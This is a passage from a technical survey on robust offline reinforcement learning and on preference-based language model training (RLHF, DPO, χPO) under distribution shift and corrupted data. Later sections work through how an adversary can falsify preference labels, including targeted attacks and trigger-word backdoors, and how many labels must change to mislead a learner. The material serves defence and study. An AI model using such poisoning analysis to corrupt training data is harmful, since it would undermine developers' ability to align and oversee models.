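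$$\frac{C\,T^3}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $T$ is the effective horizon, $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal G$ are the two classes, and $C$ is the largest density ratio of any policy in the nominal environment.

Coverage in the nominal environment is enough here because of an extra assumption that every environment in the set has the same "fail state", such as a robot lying on the ground, which gives no reward and can't be left. The worst change then moves probability from ordinary next states to the fail state, whose value is known to be zero. The factor $1/\beta$ comes from the analysis, not the problem, which approaches ordinary offline learning as the radius shrinks.

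Panaganti and colleagues trained policies on nominal data and then tested them in simulations under changed conditions. On a pole-balancing task, they varied the force on the cart and disturbed the actions, and on Hopper, they varied the stiffness of the leg joints. The robust algorithm did better under these changes than ordinary fitted Q-iteration. On Hopper, its average reward hardly fell at first and then declined more slowly than that of fitted Q-iteration.

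### Coverage under every possible change

To rely on a log that covers only one good policy, the learner needs data wherever that policy could go in any environment in the set. Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, define a robust version of the clipped single-policy coefficient:

$$C^\star_{\mathrm{rob}} = \max_{P\in\,\mathcal U}\;\max_{s,a,h}\; \frac{\min\{d_h^{\pi^\star,P}(s,a),\,1/S\}}{\nu_h(s,a)},$$

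where $\pi^\star$ is now the policy with the best worst-case value, $d_h^{\pi^\star,P}$ is its occupancy at step $h$ in environment $P$, and $\nu_h$ is the data distribution at that step.

The maximum over environments matters because a change in the environment can raise the density ratio. With harder water, the machine clogs more often, so the café's best policy spends 27% of its time rinsing a clogged machine instead of 17%. This state-action pair makes up 1% of the log, so its unclipped density ratio rises from 17 to 27. If a total variation set lets the machine enter a state that is not in the log, the ratio is infinite. A KL set cannot cause this, because under it a policy can reach only states it could already reach in the nominal environment.

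Shi and Chi combine robust value iteration for KL sets with ordinary pessimism. After a minimum number of episodes, the robust gap is at most of order

$$\frac{H^2}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{S\,C^\star_{\mathrm{rob}}}{p_{\min}\,n}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of episodes and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability that the robust policy faces in the nominal environment. Rare events matter because a KL set can make them much more likely. A radius of 0.041 is enough to raise a breakdown probability from 1% to 5%. If the log has only 100 records of the relevant pair, it shows no breakdown at all with probability 37%, and the estimated set then rules out breakdowns entirely.

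They also prove that robust learning needs at least as much data as ordinary learning when the radius is at most about $1/H$. For a radius near $\log(1/p_{\min})$, their upper and lower bounds on the number of records differ by a factor of about $H^2$.

*Double pessimism* extends the approach to large state spaces. Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, first use the log to form a confidence region $\hat{\mathcal P}$ that contains the nominal environment with high probability. They then choose the policy that maximizes

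$$\min_{P\in\hat{\mathcal P}}\;\min_{P'\in\,\mathcal U(P)} V_1^{\pi,P'}(s_1).$$

The outer minimum accounts for limited data and the inner one for later changes. With total variation, the two radii add. If the learner can estimate the café's 50% from the log to within 5 points, and the environment may change by another 10 points, the learner plans for 35%.

With high probability, the doubly pessimistic value is below the policy's true worst-case value. As in ordinary pessimism, the learned policy's own visits therefore drop out of the bound, leaving

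$$\text{robust gap} \;\le\; \sqrt{C_{\mathrm{avg}}}\,\sum_{h=1}^H \sqrt{\mathrm{Err}_h},$$

where $\mathrm{Err}_h$ is the mean squared error over the log in predicting the worst-case value of the next state. $C_{\mathrm{avg}}$ averages the density ratio over the robust policy's visits and takes the least favorable environment and step. For the café's best policy, the same average over the whole shift is 3.7 in the original environment and 7.9 with harder water. Blanchet and colleagues show that the robust gap falls as $1/\sqrt n$ for tabular problems and for several models with kernels or neural networks, but the learner must be able to solve the nested optimization.

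For linear MDPs with total variation sets, *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Shi and Chi, 2024) reduces the required sample size by at least a factor of about $d$ compared with earlier work.

### How the measure and radius affect sample size

The sharpest recent bounds assume a simulator of the nominal environment that supplies the same number of transitions for every state-action pair, which separates the difficulty of robustness from that of coverage. With such a simulator, ordinary learning needs about $SAT^3/\tau^2$ transitions for a tolerance $\tau$, where $A$ is the number of actions. The table shows the factor by which robustness multiplies this number, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The example uses $T = 20$, $\beta = 0.2$ and a smallest positive nominal probability of $p_{\min} = 0.01$.

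| Measure | Factor that suffices | Factor that is necessary | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\min\{1,\,1/(\beta T)\}$ | the same | 0.25 |
| $\chi^2$ | $1 + T\max\{\sqrt\beta,\beta\}$ | $1 + \beta T$ | 5 to 10 |
| KL, $1/T \le \beta < 1$ | $1 + \min\{e^{\beta/p_{\min}},\sqrt\beta/p_{\min}\} + T\sqrt\beta$ | $\max\{1,\;\beta e^\beta T,\;\beta^2/(p_{\min}T)\}$ | 5 to 55 |

The first two rows come from Chen and colleagues. With total variation sets, robust learning can need less data than ordinary learning because a good starting state loses its advantage sooner. An environment in the set can send any policy to the worst state with probability $\beta$ at each step. In the example, the best and worst states differ in worst-case value by at most 4.2, compared with up to 20 in ordinary learning, and values in a smaller range are easier to estimate. With $\chi^2$ sets, a small error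 in the nominal probabilities can cause a much larger error in the worst-case value.

The last row comes from *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026). The best earlier upper bound had a factor of $T/p_{\min}$, which is 2,000 in the example. Once the radius reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, about 4.6 here, the uncertainty set allows any possible next state to occur with certainty. The learner then only has to identify which next states are possible, and about $SA/p_{\min}$ transitions are enough for this, whatever the tolerance.

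### Choosing the radius

When limited data is the only concern, the logged data determine the radius of the uncertainty set. *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* (2023) takes this approach, applying distributionally robust learning to ordinary offline learning, and requires only single-policy coverage. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) replaces each estimated distribution with a high-confidence set of distributions, which gives a guaranteed lower bound on the policy's return after any number of samples.

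A formula in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) shows how such a radius depends on the number of records $m$ for a pair. In terms of total variation, it is

$$\min\Big\{1,\;\sqrt{\frac{L}{2m}}\Big\},$$

where $L$ grows with the number of states and the logarithm of the problem's size. For a log like the café's, with a failure probability of 5%, the radius is about 0.11 for 600 records and 0.82 for ten. With a radius of 0.82, rinsing a clogged machine in the second hour has a worst-case value of 0.34, less than the 0.4 for serving, so a robust learner always serves.

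These radii shrink to zero as the log grows, so they give no lasting protection against later changes. One cannot tell from a log of one environment how much that environment will change, so the radius must be chosen some other way. For example, if clean machines in other towns stay clean after 30% to 60% of serving hours, a radius of 0.2 around the café's 50% covers them all. It covers the next town only if that town resembles the others. One can also choose the radius based on the loss one is willing to accept. For the simulation lemma to guarantee that a fixed policy's loss stays below 1 over 20 steps, $\beta$ must be at most about 0.5%.

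### What robustness costs if nothing changes

Let $\pi_R$ be the policy with the best worst-case value and $\pi^\star$ the best policy for the nominal environment. For total variation sets, the nominal return of $\pi_R$ is at least its worst-case value, which is at least the worst-case value of $\pi^\star$. By the simulation lemma, the worst-case value of $\pi^\star$ is at most $H(H-1)\beta/2$ below its nominal return. If the environment stays the same, using $\pi_R$ instead of $\pi^\star$ therefore lowers the return by at most 1.9 for $H = 20$ and $\beta = 0.01$.

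Larger radii can reduce reward more. Suppose a learner must choose one of two machines to use for 20 steps. The fast one earns 1 per step but has a 1% chance per step of breaking permanently. The slow one earns 0.7 per step and never breaks.

| | Fast machine | Slow machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal environment | 18.2 | 14.0 |
| Worst case, KL radius 0.041 | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Worst case, total variation radius 0.04 | 12.8 | 9.8 |

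With the KL set, the robust choice is the slow machine. It loses 4.2 if nothing changes and gains 1.2 if the fast machine's breakdown probability rises to 5%. If these are the only two possibilities, the slow machine is better on average only if the rise is more than 78% likely.

With the total variation set, the robust choice is the fast machine, because this set also allows the slow one to break. Both sets let the fast machine's breakdown probability rise to 5%, but they lead to opposite decisions. Choosing a measure therefore requires judging which failures are possible, and using a larger radius does not remove that requirement.

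The Bayesian approach described earlier averages over plausible environments instead of planning for the worst one. Ni and colleagues prove that when a bandit's logged data omit an action, the Bayesian policy outperforms the robust one by a margin that depends on how well the data cover good actions.

### Changed environments and altered records

An uncertainty set is centered on an estimate from the log. If an adversary has forged the café's ten records of rinsing a clogged machine, the estimated chance that rinsing works can be 0%, and a total variation set of radius 0.1 then allows a chance of at most 10%. The true chance is 100%, far outside the set, so planning for the worst case within the set gives no protection against the forgery.

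In the tabular case, if the states and actions are genuine, a radius of $\varepsilon/\nu(s,a)$ for each state-action pair, plus an allowance for sampling error, would protect against the forgeries. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the radius is 0.017 for serving from a clean machine but 1 for rinsing a clogged one, and a radius of 1 allows any outcome.

An algorithm that tolerates altered records can also give a guarantee when the environment changes. One can pair draws from two distributions so that they differ with probability equal to the total variation distance between the distributions. If this distance is at most $\beta$ for the old and new next-state distributions, unaltered records from the old environment look like records from the new one with about a share $\beta$ or less of the next states altered. The guarantee for that level of contamination then applies in the new environment. It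 is weak, because the corruption term for robust value iteration under partial coverage is of order $H^2d\sqrt{\kappa\beta}$. Ignoring constants, this is at least 40 for $H = 20$ and $\beta = 0.01$, which is twice the largest possible gap. The simulation lemma adds only 3.8 in the same case.

If the records are corrupted and the environment also changes, the two losses add up. A corruption-robust algorithm bounds the gap in the clean training environment, and by the simulation lemma, the change adds at most $H(H-1)\beta$ to that bound. For example, if the gap after training on a corrupted log is 1.5, a 1% change ($\beta = 0.01$) over 20 steps ($H = 20$) raises it to at most 5.3.

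Few algorithms address both corrupted data and distribution shift. Ye and Yang propose one, but the shift must be known. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* studies environments that respond to the deployed policy, as when drivers choose new routes after a city changes its traffic lights. In each round, the learner receives data from the current environment. An adversary can replace the rewards and next states in a share $\varepsilon$ of the records, and the false rewards can be of any size. Every state-action pair must have a positive chance of appearing in the data. If all states are reachable, the learner can ensure this by mixing some random exploration into its policy. The learner sees new data after each change, whereas robust MDP methods must account for the change in advance.

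## Corrupted human preferences in language model training

Every record discussed so far has contained a reward. Developers instead train language models on human comparisons, because most people can say which of two answers they prefer but few could give an answer an exact score, such as 7.3. Some comparisons are mislabeled because people misread an answer, and others because someone falsified the label. Comparisons also contain less information than rewards, which changes what the data must cover and how much damage a false label can do.

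### From comparisons to a policy

A preference record consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that shows which response a person preferred. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action, so an episode usually has one step. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes a hidden reward $r$. The probability that a person prefers response $a^1$ to $a^0$ is

$$\Pr(a^1 \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(r(s,a^1) - r(s,a^0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

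The probability that a labeler prefers one response over another is 50% if their rewards are equal, 73% if the first response's reward is higher by 1, and 99.3% if it is higher by 5. Adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so the labels carry information only about differences in reward.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model $r$ to the labels in these records by maximum likelihood. It then trains the policy to earn a high reward under $r$, usually with a penalty for departing from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the language model before this training. If the penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$.

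Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, solves this formula for the reward:

$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}.$$

The last term cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, so one can put the rest into the Bradley–Terry model and fit the policy directly to the labels, without a separate reward model.

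The suboptimality gap still refers to the true reward and leaves out the KL penalty.

### Both methods as logistic regression

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, show that under linear assumptions RLHF and DPO solve the same regression problem. If the reward is $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta^\star$, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

$$\Pr(a^1 \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(x^\top\theta), \qquad x = \phi(s,a^1) - \phi(s,a^0),$$

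with $\theta = \theta^\star$. This is logistic regression on feature differences. For DPO, they assume that the policy is *log-linear*, meaning that the probability of a response is proportional to $e^{\phi^\top\theta}$. The same equation then holds, with $\theta$ equal to $\beta$ times the difference between the optimal policy's weights and the reference policy's. A bound on the error in the estimated weights therefore leads to a bound on the gap for either method.

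Coverage now has to refer to differences too. Let $\Sigma^{\text{diff}}_{\pi,\pi'}$ be the second-moment matrix of $\phi(s,a)-\phi(s,a')$ when $a$ comes from $\pi$ and $a'$ from $\pi'$. If the reference policy generated both responses in each record, the relative condition number of a comparator $\tilde\pi$ is

$$\kappa = \sup_w \frac{w^\top \Sigma^{\text{diff}}_{\tilde\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,w}{w^\top \Sigma^{\text{diff}}_{\pi_{\text{ref}},\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,w}.$$

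Preference data can cover the features of responses well but the feature differences within pairs badly. For example, if a model always answers in the language of the prompt, the log may contain thousands of French and English responses, but both responses in each pair are in the same language. The labels therefore don't reveal whether people would like English answers to French prompts. If language has its own feature, $\kappa$ is infinite for a comparator that gives such answers.

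### Why DPO needs broader coverage

Suppose there is one prompt with three possible responses, each with its own feature. The reference policy gives response A with probability 50%, B with 49.9% and C with 0.1%. $\kappa$ is 1.0 for the comparator that always gives B and 500 for the one that always gives C.

Among 1,000 pairs, about two compare C with something else. If both labels favor C, by chance or because someone forged them, the likelihood keeps rising as C's implied reward grows. DPO trained to convergence without a limit on the weights would then move almost all its probability to C, even though the other 998 pairs don't include C.

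A pessimistic form of RLHF avoids this. It forms a confidence set $\Theta$ of plausible weight vectors and chooses the policy that maximizes

$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\phi^\top\theta\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\phi^\top\theta\big]\Big).$$

Subtracting the reference policy's reward is necessary because the labels only limit uncertainty about differences in reward. Because only two records involve C, the set includes weights that make C much worse than A and B, so C gets a low score. As in pessimistic value iteration, the learned policy's errors drop out of the proof, and the suboptimality gap depends only on how well the data cover the comparator policy.

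DPO has no such confidence set. Its proof bounds the gap by the distance between the learned policy and the optimal one. For log-linear policies, that distance depends on how the features vary under some policy between the two. Nobody knows that policy in advance, so Zhou and colleagues use the largest coefficient in the whole policy class, with both responses in the numerator drawn from the same policy. The bound grows with the square root of this largest coefficient. In the example, a policy that splits its probability evenly between A and C has a coefficient of about 250. Yuda Song and colleagues showed in 2024 that standard DPO needs this broader coverage.

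The advantage comes from pessimism, not from a separate reward model. If RLHF simply maximizes the estimated reward, Zhou and colleagues' bound depends on the error in the whole weight vector, and the data limit this error only under uniform coverage. Developers commonly use RLHF with a KL penalty, which is not the same as this confidence set.

### What false labels cost in the linear case

Zhou and colleagues let an adversary inspect the data and change up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels, but not the prompts or responses. Let $B$ be the largest possible reward difference between two responses, and let $1/\gamma = 2 + e^B + e^{-B}$. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, pessimistic RLHF then has

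$$\text{gap} \lesssim \frac{\sqrt{d\kappa}}{\gamma}\left(\sqrt\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac dn}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs. With uniform coverage $\xi$ of the feature differences, the corruption term becomes $\varepsilon/(\gamma\xi)$. These are the same powers of $\varepsilon$ as for data with rewards, and they arise in the same way.

For $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the corruption term exceeds the sampling term once there are more than about 1,000 pairs. The bound for DPO has the same two terms, but $B\sqrt{\kappa_\Pi}$ replaces $\sqrt{d\kappa}$, and $\gamma$ depends on $\beta B$ instead of $B$. Here $\kappa_\Pi$ is the coefficient for the whole class, and $B$ is the upper limit on the length of the policy's weight vector.

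### Three coverage conditions for longer episodes

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, by Debmalya Mandal and colleagues, considers episodes of $H$ steps in a linear MDP and a stronger adversary. Each record is now a pair of whole trajectories with a label, and the adversary can completely rewrite a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the records. The learner robustly estimates the reward weights and then runs robust value iteration as a subroutine. The steps between these two depend on the coverage.

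With **uniform coverage**, the learner estimates the weights by *trimmed maximum likelihood*. It fits the weights, drops the fraction $\varepsilon$ of comparisons that are least likely under the fit, and refits, until the likelihood barely improves. Trimming protects against false labels but not against forged trajectories, so before trimming, the learner rescales the feature differences with a robust estimate of their covariance and filters out extreme ones. It then runs robust value iteration once with the estimated rewards to get the policy.

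The resulting loss is nearly linear in $\varepsilon$, but "nearly" covers a substantial factor. The bound contains

$$\varepsilon\,\exp\!\Big(\sqrt{\log\tfrac{1}{2\delta\varepsilon}}\Big),$$

which for $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and a failure probability of $\delta = 5\%$ is 0.14. The square root of $\varepsilon$ is only 0.1. Ignoring other factors, the nearly linear rate is the smaller of the two only if less than about 0.36% of the data is false.

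When the data cover **only a comparator**, as measured by $\kappa$, the learner needs pessimism. Among all reward weights whose likelihood is close to the maximum, it finds those that minimize the best achievable return minus the reference policy's return. This problem is convex because the best return is a maximum of linear functions of the weights. Solving it by gradient descent requires a gradient, but robust value iteration produces only a policy and an estimate of its value.

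Mandal and colleagues estimate the slope by changing the weights slightly at random and running the subroutine again. If each value is off by $f$ and the change has size $\mu$, the slope is off by about $f/\mu$ and the function is blurred by about $\mu$. Setting $\mu \approx \sqrt f$ balances the two errors and leaves an error of order $\sqrt f$. Since $f$ is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, the final loss is of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. The number of runs is of order $H^{3/2}d^5/\varepsilon^3$. With one step, ten features and 1% corruption, this is $10^{11}$ runs, ignoring constants, so the algorithm is only of theoretical interest.

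A subroutine that also returns its policy's average features removes the difficulty, because this average is the slope. Mandal and colleagues build one from the linear-programming form of the decision problem, using robust gradient estimates. The loss is then of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, but the comparator's average feature vector $\bar\phi$ must satisfy $\bar\phi^\top\Sigma^{-2}\bar\phi < \nu$ for some constant $\nu$, where $\Sigma$ is a second-moment matrix of the logged features. Squaring the inverse makes the condition stricter where data are rare. In a tabular log like the café's, the expression is the sum of squared density ratios. It is about 280 for the best policy, whereas $\kappa$ is 17.

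| The data cover | The subroutine returns | Loss grows as | Runs needed, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction | A policy | nearly $\varepsilon$ | 1 |
| The comparator, measured by $\kappa$ | A policy and its estimated value | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | $H^{3/2}d^5/\varepsilon^3$ |
| The comparator, measured by $\nu$ | Also the policy's average features | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | $1/(\varepsilon\nu)$ |

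For one-step problems, Zhou and colleagues' rate of $\sqrt\varepsilon$ under a finite $\kappa$ improves on $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. Their algorithm is also much simpler, but it does not protect against forged responses.

Nika and colleagues extend this approach to games in which each record has one label per agent. The data must satisfy two coverage conditions. Feature differences between trajectories must reveal the rewards, and the features visited at each step must reveal the transitions. The linear programming method has no counterpart for such games, so they find another substitute for the slope. The true equilibrium nearly minimizes the gap under every plausible reward. They therefore use the slope at that equilibrium, and approximate that slope by the average feature difference between the two policies that generated the data. This preserves the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ rate.

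### The missing factor

In logistic regression, the curvature of the log-likelihood determines how precisely the weights can be estimated. For a pair in which a person prefers the first response with probability $p$, the curvature is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This factor is largest, at 1/4, when people are evenly split, and close to zero when nearly everyone agrees. If reward differences are at most $B$, it can be as small as $\gamma = 1/(2+e^B+e^{-B})$. A proof that bounds the error in the weights has to use this smallest value.

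Zhou and colleagues point out that Mandal and colleagues' proof for uniform coverage used 1/4 instead. The step relied on the true inequality $e^u + e^{-u} \ge 2$, but a minus sign in front of the expression reverses it. The objection is correct. The stated bound therefore lacked a factor of $1/\gamma$, which can be large. The last column of the table shows the share of false labels above which a corruption term of $\varepsilon/(\gamma\xi)$ exceeds $B$ and is therefore vacuous. It assumes ten features, the best possible coverage ($\xi = 0.1$) and a constant of 1.

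| Largest reward difference $B$ | Strongest preference | $1/\gamma$ | Vacuous above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 0.005% |

Mandal and colleagues repair the step in a revision dated July 1, 2026. The curvature in that step now has a factor of $e^{-2L}$, where $L$ bounds the length of a feature vector, and the theorem has a matching factor of $e^{2L}$. The revision does not cite Zhou and colleagues, and its introduction and summary table still give the bound without the factor. Nika and colleagues also use trimmed maximum likelihood, and their list of bounds for several agents lacks such a factor too.

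The repair may be incomplete. The revised proof assumes that every reward difference is at most $L$, which would follow if the weight vector had length at most 1, but the algorithm searches over weight vectors of length up to $\sqrt{Hd}$. Without a further limit on the rewards, the exponent would also have to grow with $\sqrt{Hd}$.

The dispute concerns only the result for uniform coverage. The analysis for the other two conditions already assumes a limit on how fast the reward difference changes with the preference probability, and the smallest such limit is $1/\gamma$.

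Part of the exponential factor reflects a real difficulty, though it looks like a defect of the proof. A response that is better by 10 wins 99.995% of comparisons, and one that is better by 8 wins 99.966%. An adversary can therefore make a difference of 10 look like one of 8 by changing three labels in 10,000. The learner would still rank these two responses correctly, so the error does harm only when the learner has to weigh this difference against another, for example when a response is better on one feature and worse on a second. Zhou and colleagues note that the factor appears in nearly all existing bounds for preference data.

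### A stronger penalty for rare responses

Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed a remedy for DPO's coverage problem in 2024. Their method, χPO, changes only the formula for the implied reward. If $u = \pi(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$ is the factor by which training has raised a response's probability, DPO uses $\beta\log u$ and χPO uses

$$\beta\,(u + \log u).$$

This corresponds to adding a $\chi^2$-divergence penalty to the KL penalty. The logarithm grows slowly, so under DPO a modest reward produces a very large increase in probability. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and response C has a reference probability of 0.1%, but its reward, as estimated from the labels, is higher than that of A and B by 1. The policy fitted to this estimate produces C with probability 96% under DPO and 0.9% under χPO. χPO therefore loses little if the estimate is wrong, but it also gains little if the estimate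 is right, so the learner has to lower $\beta$ as data accumulate to benefit from correct estimates.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, attribute χPO's guarantee to the pessimism that the extra term introduces. The bound depends on the coverage of a single comparator, through

$$C^{\tilde\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\left[\frac{\tilde\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right],$$

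which averages the density ratio over the comparator's own responses. The $\chi^2$ divergence between the comparator and the reference policy is the same quantity up to shifting and scaling, so the penalty directly limits how poorly covered the learned policy can be. $C^{\tilde\pi}$ is 2 for the comparator that always gives B and 1,000 for the one that always gives C. The result does not require linear rewards. It holds for any finite class of policies that contains the best policy under the combined penalty, if the implied rewards are bounded.

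Zhou, Wu and colleagues then make χPO robust to false labels by changing the loss function. DPO and χPO use the log loss, which has no upper limit. If the policy predicts a preference with 99.9% confidence and the label is the opposite, the log loss is 6.9, and it keeps growing with the confidence. Their version uses the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, which never exceeds 1. They prove a bound whose corruption term is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

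### A linear rate against a weaker adversary

Weng, He and Zhou (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, improve this term to order $\varepsilon$ without changing the algorithm. Up to constants, the bound is

$$\text{gap} \lesssim e^{2R}\,\frac VR\,\sqrt{C^{\tilde\pi}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \varepsilon\right),$$

where rewards lie between 0 and $R$, $V \ge R$ limits the differences in implied reward, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. With 1% of the labels false, the corruption term is a tenth of what it was. The exponential factor remains, and for $R = 5$ it is again 22,000.

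The improvement depends on the adversary being unable to concentrate false labels on a particular kind of pair. Both papers apply Huber's model to each label separately, so the false labels can favor a particular response, but the expected label for every pair, however rare, shifts only by order $\varepsilon$. A regression on such labels has a squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$, and so an error of order $\varepsilon$. The earlier proof did not use this property and had a squared error of order $\varepsilon$, and so an error of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, though Zhou, Wu and colleagues already suspected that it could be improved.

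Weng and colleagues leave stronger adversaries as an open problem. An example shows that the linear rate cannot hold against an adversary that chooses which labels to change. Suppose that on 10% of prompts the reference policy gives an unusual response with probability 10% and the usual response otherwise. The unusual response is either better or worse by 1, so it wins either 73% or 27% of comparisons with the usual one. Pairs with one response of each kind make up 1.8% of the log. The adversary can make these pairs look evenly split in both cases by changing 0.4% of all labels.

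The learner then cannot tell whether to give the unusual response, and whatever it does, it loses at least 0.05 in one of the two cases. This happens even though the comparator that always gives this response on those prompts is well covered, with $C^{\tilde\pi} = 1.9$. If both shares are $\sqrt\varepsilon$ instead of 10%, the adversary needs to change less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels, the loss is $\sqrt\varepsilon/2$, and $C^{\tilde\pi}$ stays below 2. Under Huber's model with $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the unusual response's win rate would move by less than one percentage point, and the learner could clearly tell the two cases apart from a large log.

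Huber's model therefore suits careless labelers, whose mistakes do not depend on the pair being compared, but not an attacker who targets one topic or plants a backdoor that only certain trigger words activate. Honest labelers' mistakes can also cluster, for example on technical questions that most of them cannot judge.

Weng and colleagues write that the algorithm needs no knowledge of $\varepsilon$, but the theorem states only that a suitable penalty strength $\beta$ exists. In their proof for data without corruption, the best $\beta$ is proportional to the estimation error. If the same choice is necessary for corrupted data, setting $\beta$ requires at least a rough idea of $\varepsilon$. It also remains open whether the log loss, which developers commonly use, has any comparable guarantee under Huber's model.

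A similar bound holds when the model keeps generating new responses during training and people label them. Its corruption term is again linear in $\varepsilon$. The bound replaces the log's coverage coefficient with one that measures how well a single distribution could cover all the policies in the class, because the learner can now generate responses missing from the log.

### Labels flipped on purpose

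Preferences can reveal private opinions, so a system may flip each label with a known probability $q$ before storing it. Any single label is then deniable, but the learner can correct for the flips on average by centering the labels and multiplying them by

$$c = \frac{1}{1-2q}.$$

This adds noise but no bias, so the loss still shrinks to zero as the log grows. If $q$ is 20%, $c$ is 1.67, and the learner needs about 2.8 times as many records for the same guarantee. Ordinary labeling mistakes behave the same way if they are equally likely in both directions and their rate is known.

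If an adversary also falsifies labels, the harm depends on whether they do so before or after the random flipping. A label forged before the flipping does no more harm than it would without privacy. If the forgery comes after, the correction multiplies it by $c$ as well, and the corruption term in the bounds grows by that factor. With $q = 38\%$, a setting from the experiments below, $c$ is about 4. Zhou and colleagues report that the order also had an effect in experiments with GPT2-large, a small language model from 2019.

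Weng and colleagues tested three loss functions on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of paired responses with safety labels. They kept pairs in which exactly one response was safe, flipped 38% of the labels at random and trained GPT2-large on 1,442 pairs, with five training runs per loss function. A larger language model then compared the trained models' answers to 170 new prompts with those of the model before preference training.

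| Loss function | Share of comparisons won | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss that accounts for the flips | 61.5% | 2.8 |
| Log loss with corrected labels | 62.0% | 2.5 |
| Square loss | 61.6% | 2.3 |

The three methods performed equally well, as the theory predicts for private labels. The experiment had no forged labels, so it does not test whether the loss from corruption grows as $\varepsilon$ or $\sqrt\varepsilon$, or whether the square loss is more robust. Mandal and colleagues' experiments do not answer these questions either, since they used a simulated grid world with linear rewards.

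### Coverage by the pretrained model

In all of these methods, the reference policy determines which responses people compare. A good response that the model almost never gives will be missing from the log, and honest labeling cannot make up for that. The quality of the data therefore depends partly on *pretraining*, the earlier stage in which the model learns to predict text.

The simplest case is *best-of-N* sampling, in which the model generates $N$ responses and a reward model selects the best one. If a single response is good with probability $p$, at least one of $N$ is good with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. With 300 samples, this probability is 95% if $p$ is 1%, but only 0.03% if $p$ is one in a million, even if the reward model is perfect. Reinforcement learning on the model's own responses has the same limitation, because it can reinforce a good response only if the model generates one.

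In *The Coverage Principle* (2025), Fan Chen, Audrey Huang and colleagues measure coverage by how often the model gives a good response a probability more than $N$ times too small. They show that good coverage in this sense is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N and similar methods to work.

The usual measure of pretraining, cross-entropy loss, averages the logarithm of the same ratio and can be misleading. Suppose each prompt has one good response. One model gives it with probability 1% on every prompt. Another always gives it on 99% of prompts, but on the remaining 1% its probability is practically zero, about $e^{-460}$. Both have an average loss of 4.6. With ten samples, the first model finds the good response about 10% of the time and the second 99% of the time. With 1,000 samples, the first almost always succeeds, while the second still fails on 1% of prompts. Chen, Huang and colleagues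 also prove that coverage improves faster with more pretraining data than cross-entropy does, without the same dependence on text length.

Best-of-N limits distribution shift because it returns each response with at most $N$ times the language model's probability of producing it. The reward model's average error on the selected responses is therefore at most $N$ times its average error on the language model's ordinary responses. This bound loosens as $N$ grows. Suppose false labels have led the reward model to rate response C above all others, and the language model produces C with probability 0.1%. Best-of-10 then returns C about 1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 returns it about 63% of the time.

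## What the guarantees imply for a deployed policy

Before patients depend on a policy trained on a hospital's records, the hospital wants to know how badly the policy could perform. To use one of the bounds above, it needs a value for every quantity in the bound. Even a small bound limits only the average loss relative to a particular comparator, as measured by a particular reward.

### Estimating the inputs

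The developer can fill in the horizon $H$ and the number of features $d$ in the bound for robust value iteration under partial coverage, but $\kappa$ and $\varepsilon$ are harder to obtain. The theorem also leaves some constants and a polynomial in $d$ unspecified.

If the comparator is the optimal policy, $\kappa$ is unknown, because calculating it requires knowing which states that policy visits. The developer can avoid this problem by using the policy that produced the log as the comparator. Its $\kappa$ is 1, and a hospital probably cares most about the comparison with current practice. For any other comparator, the developer must estimate its occupancy from the log, and this estimate is least reliable where the log has little data.

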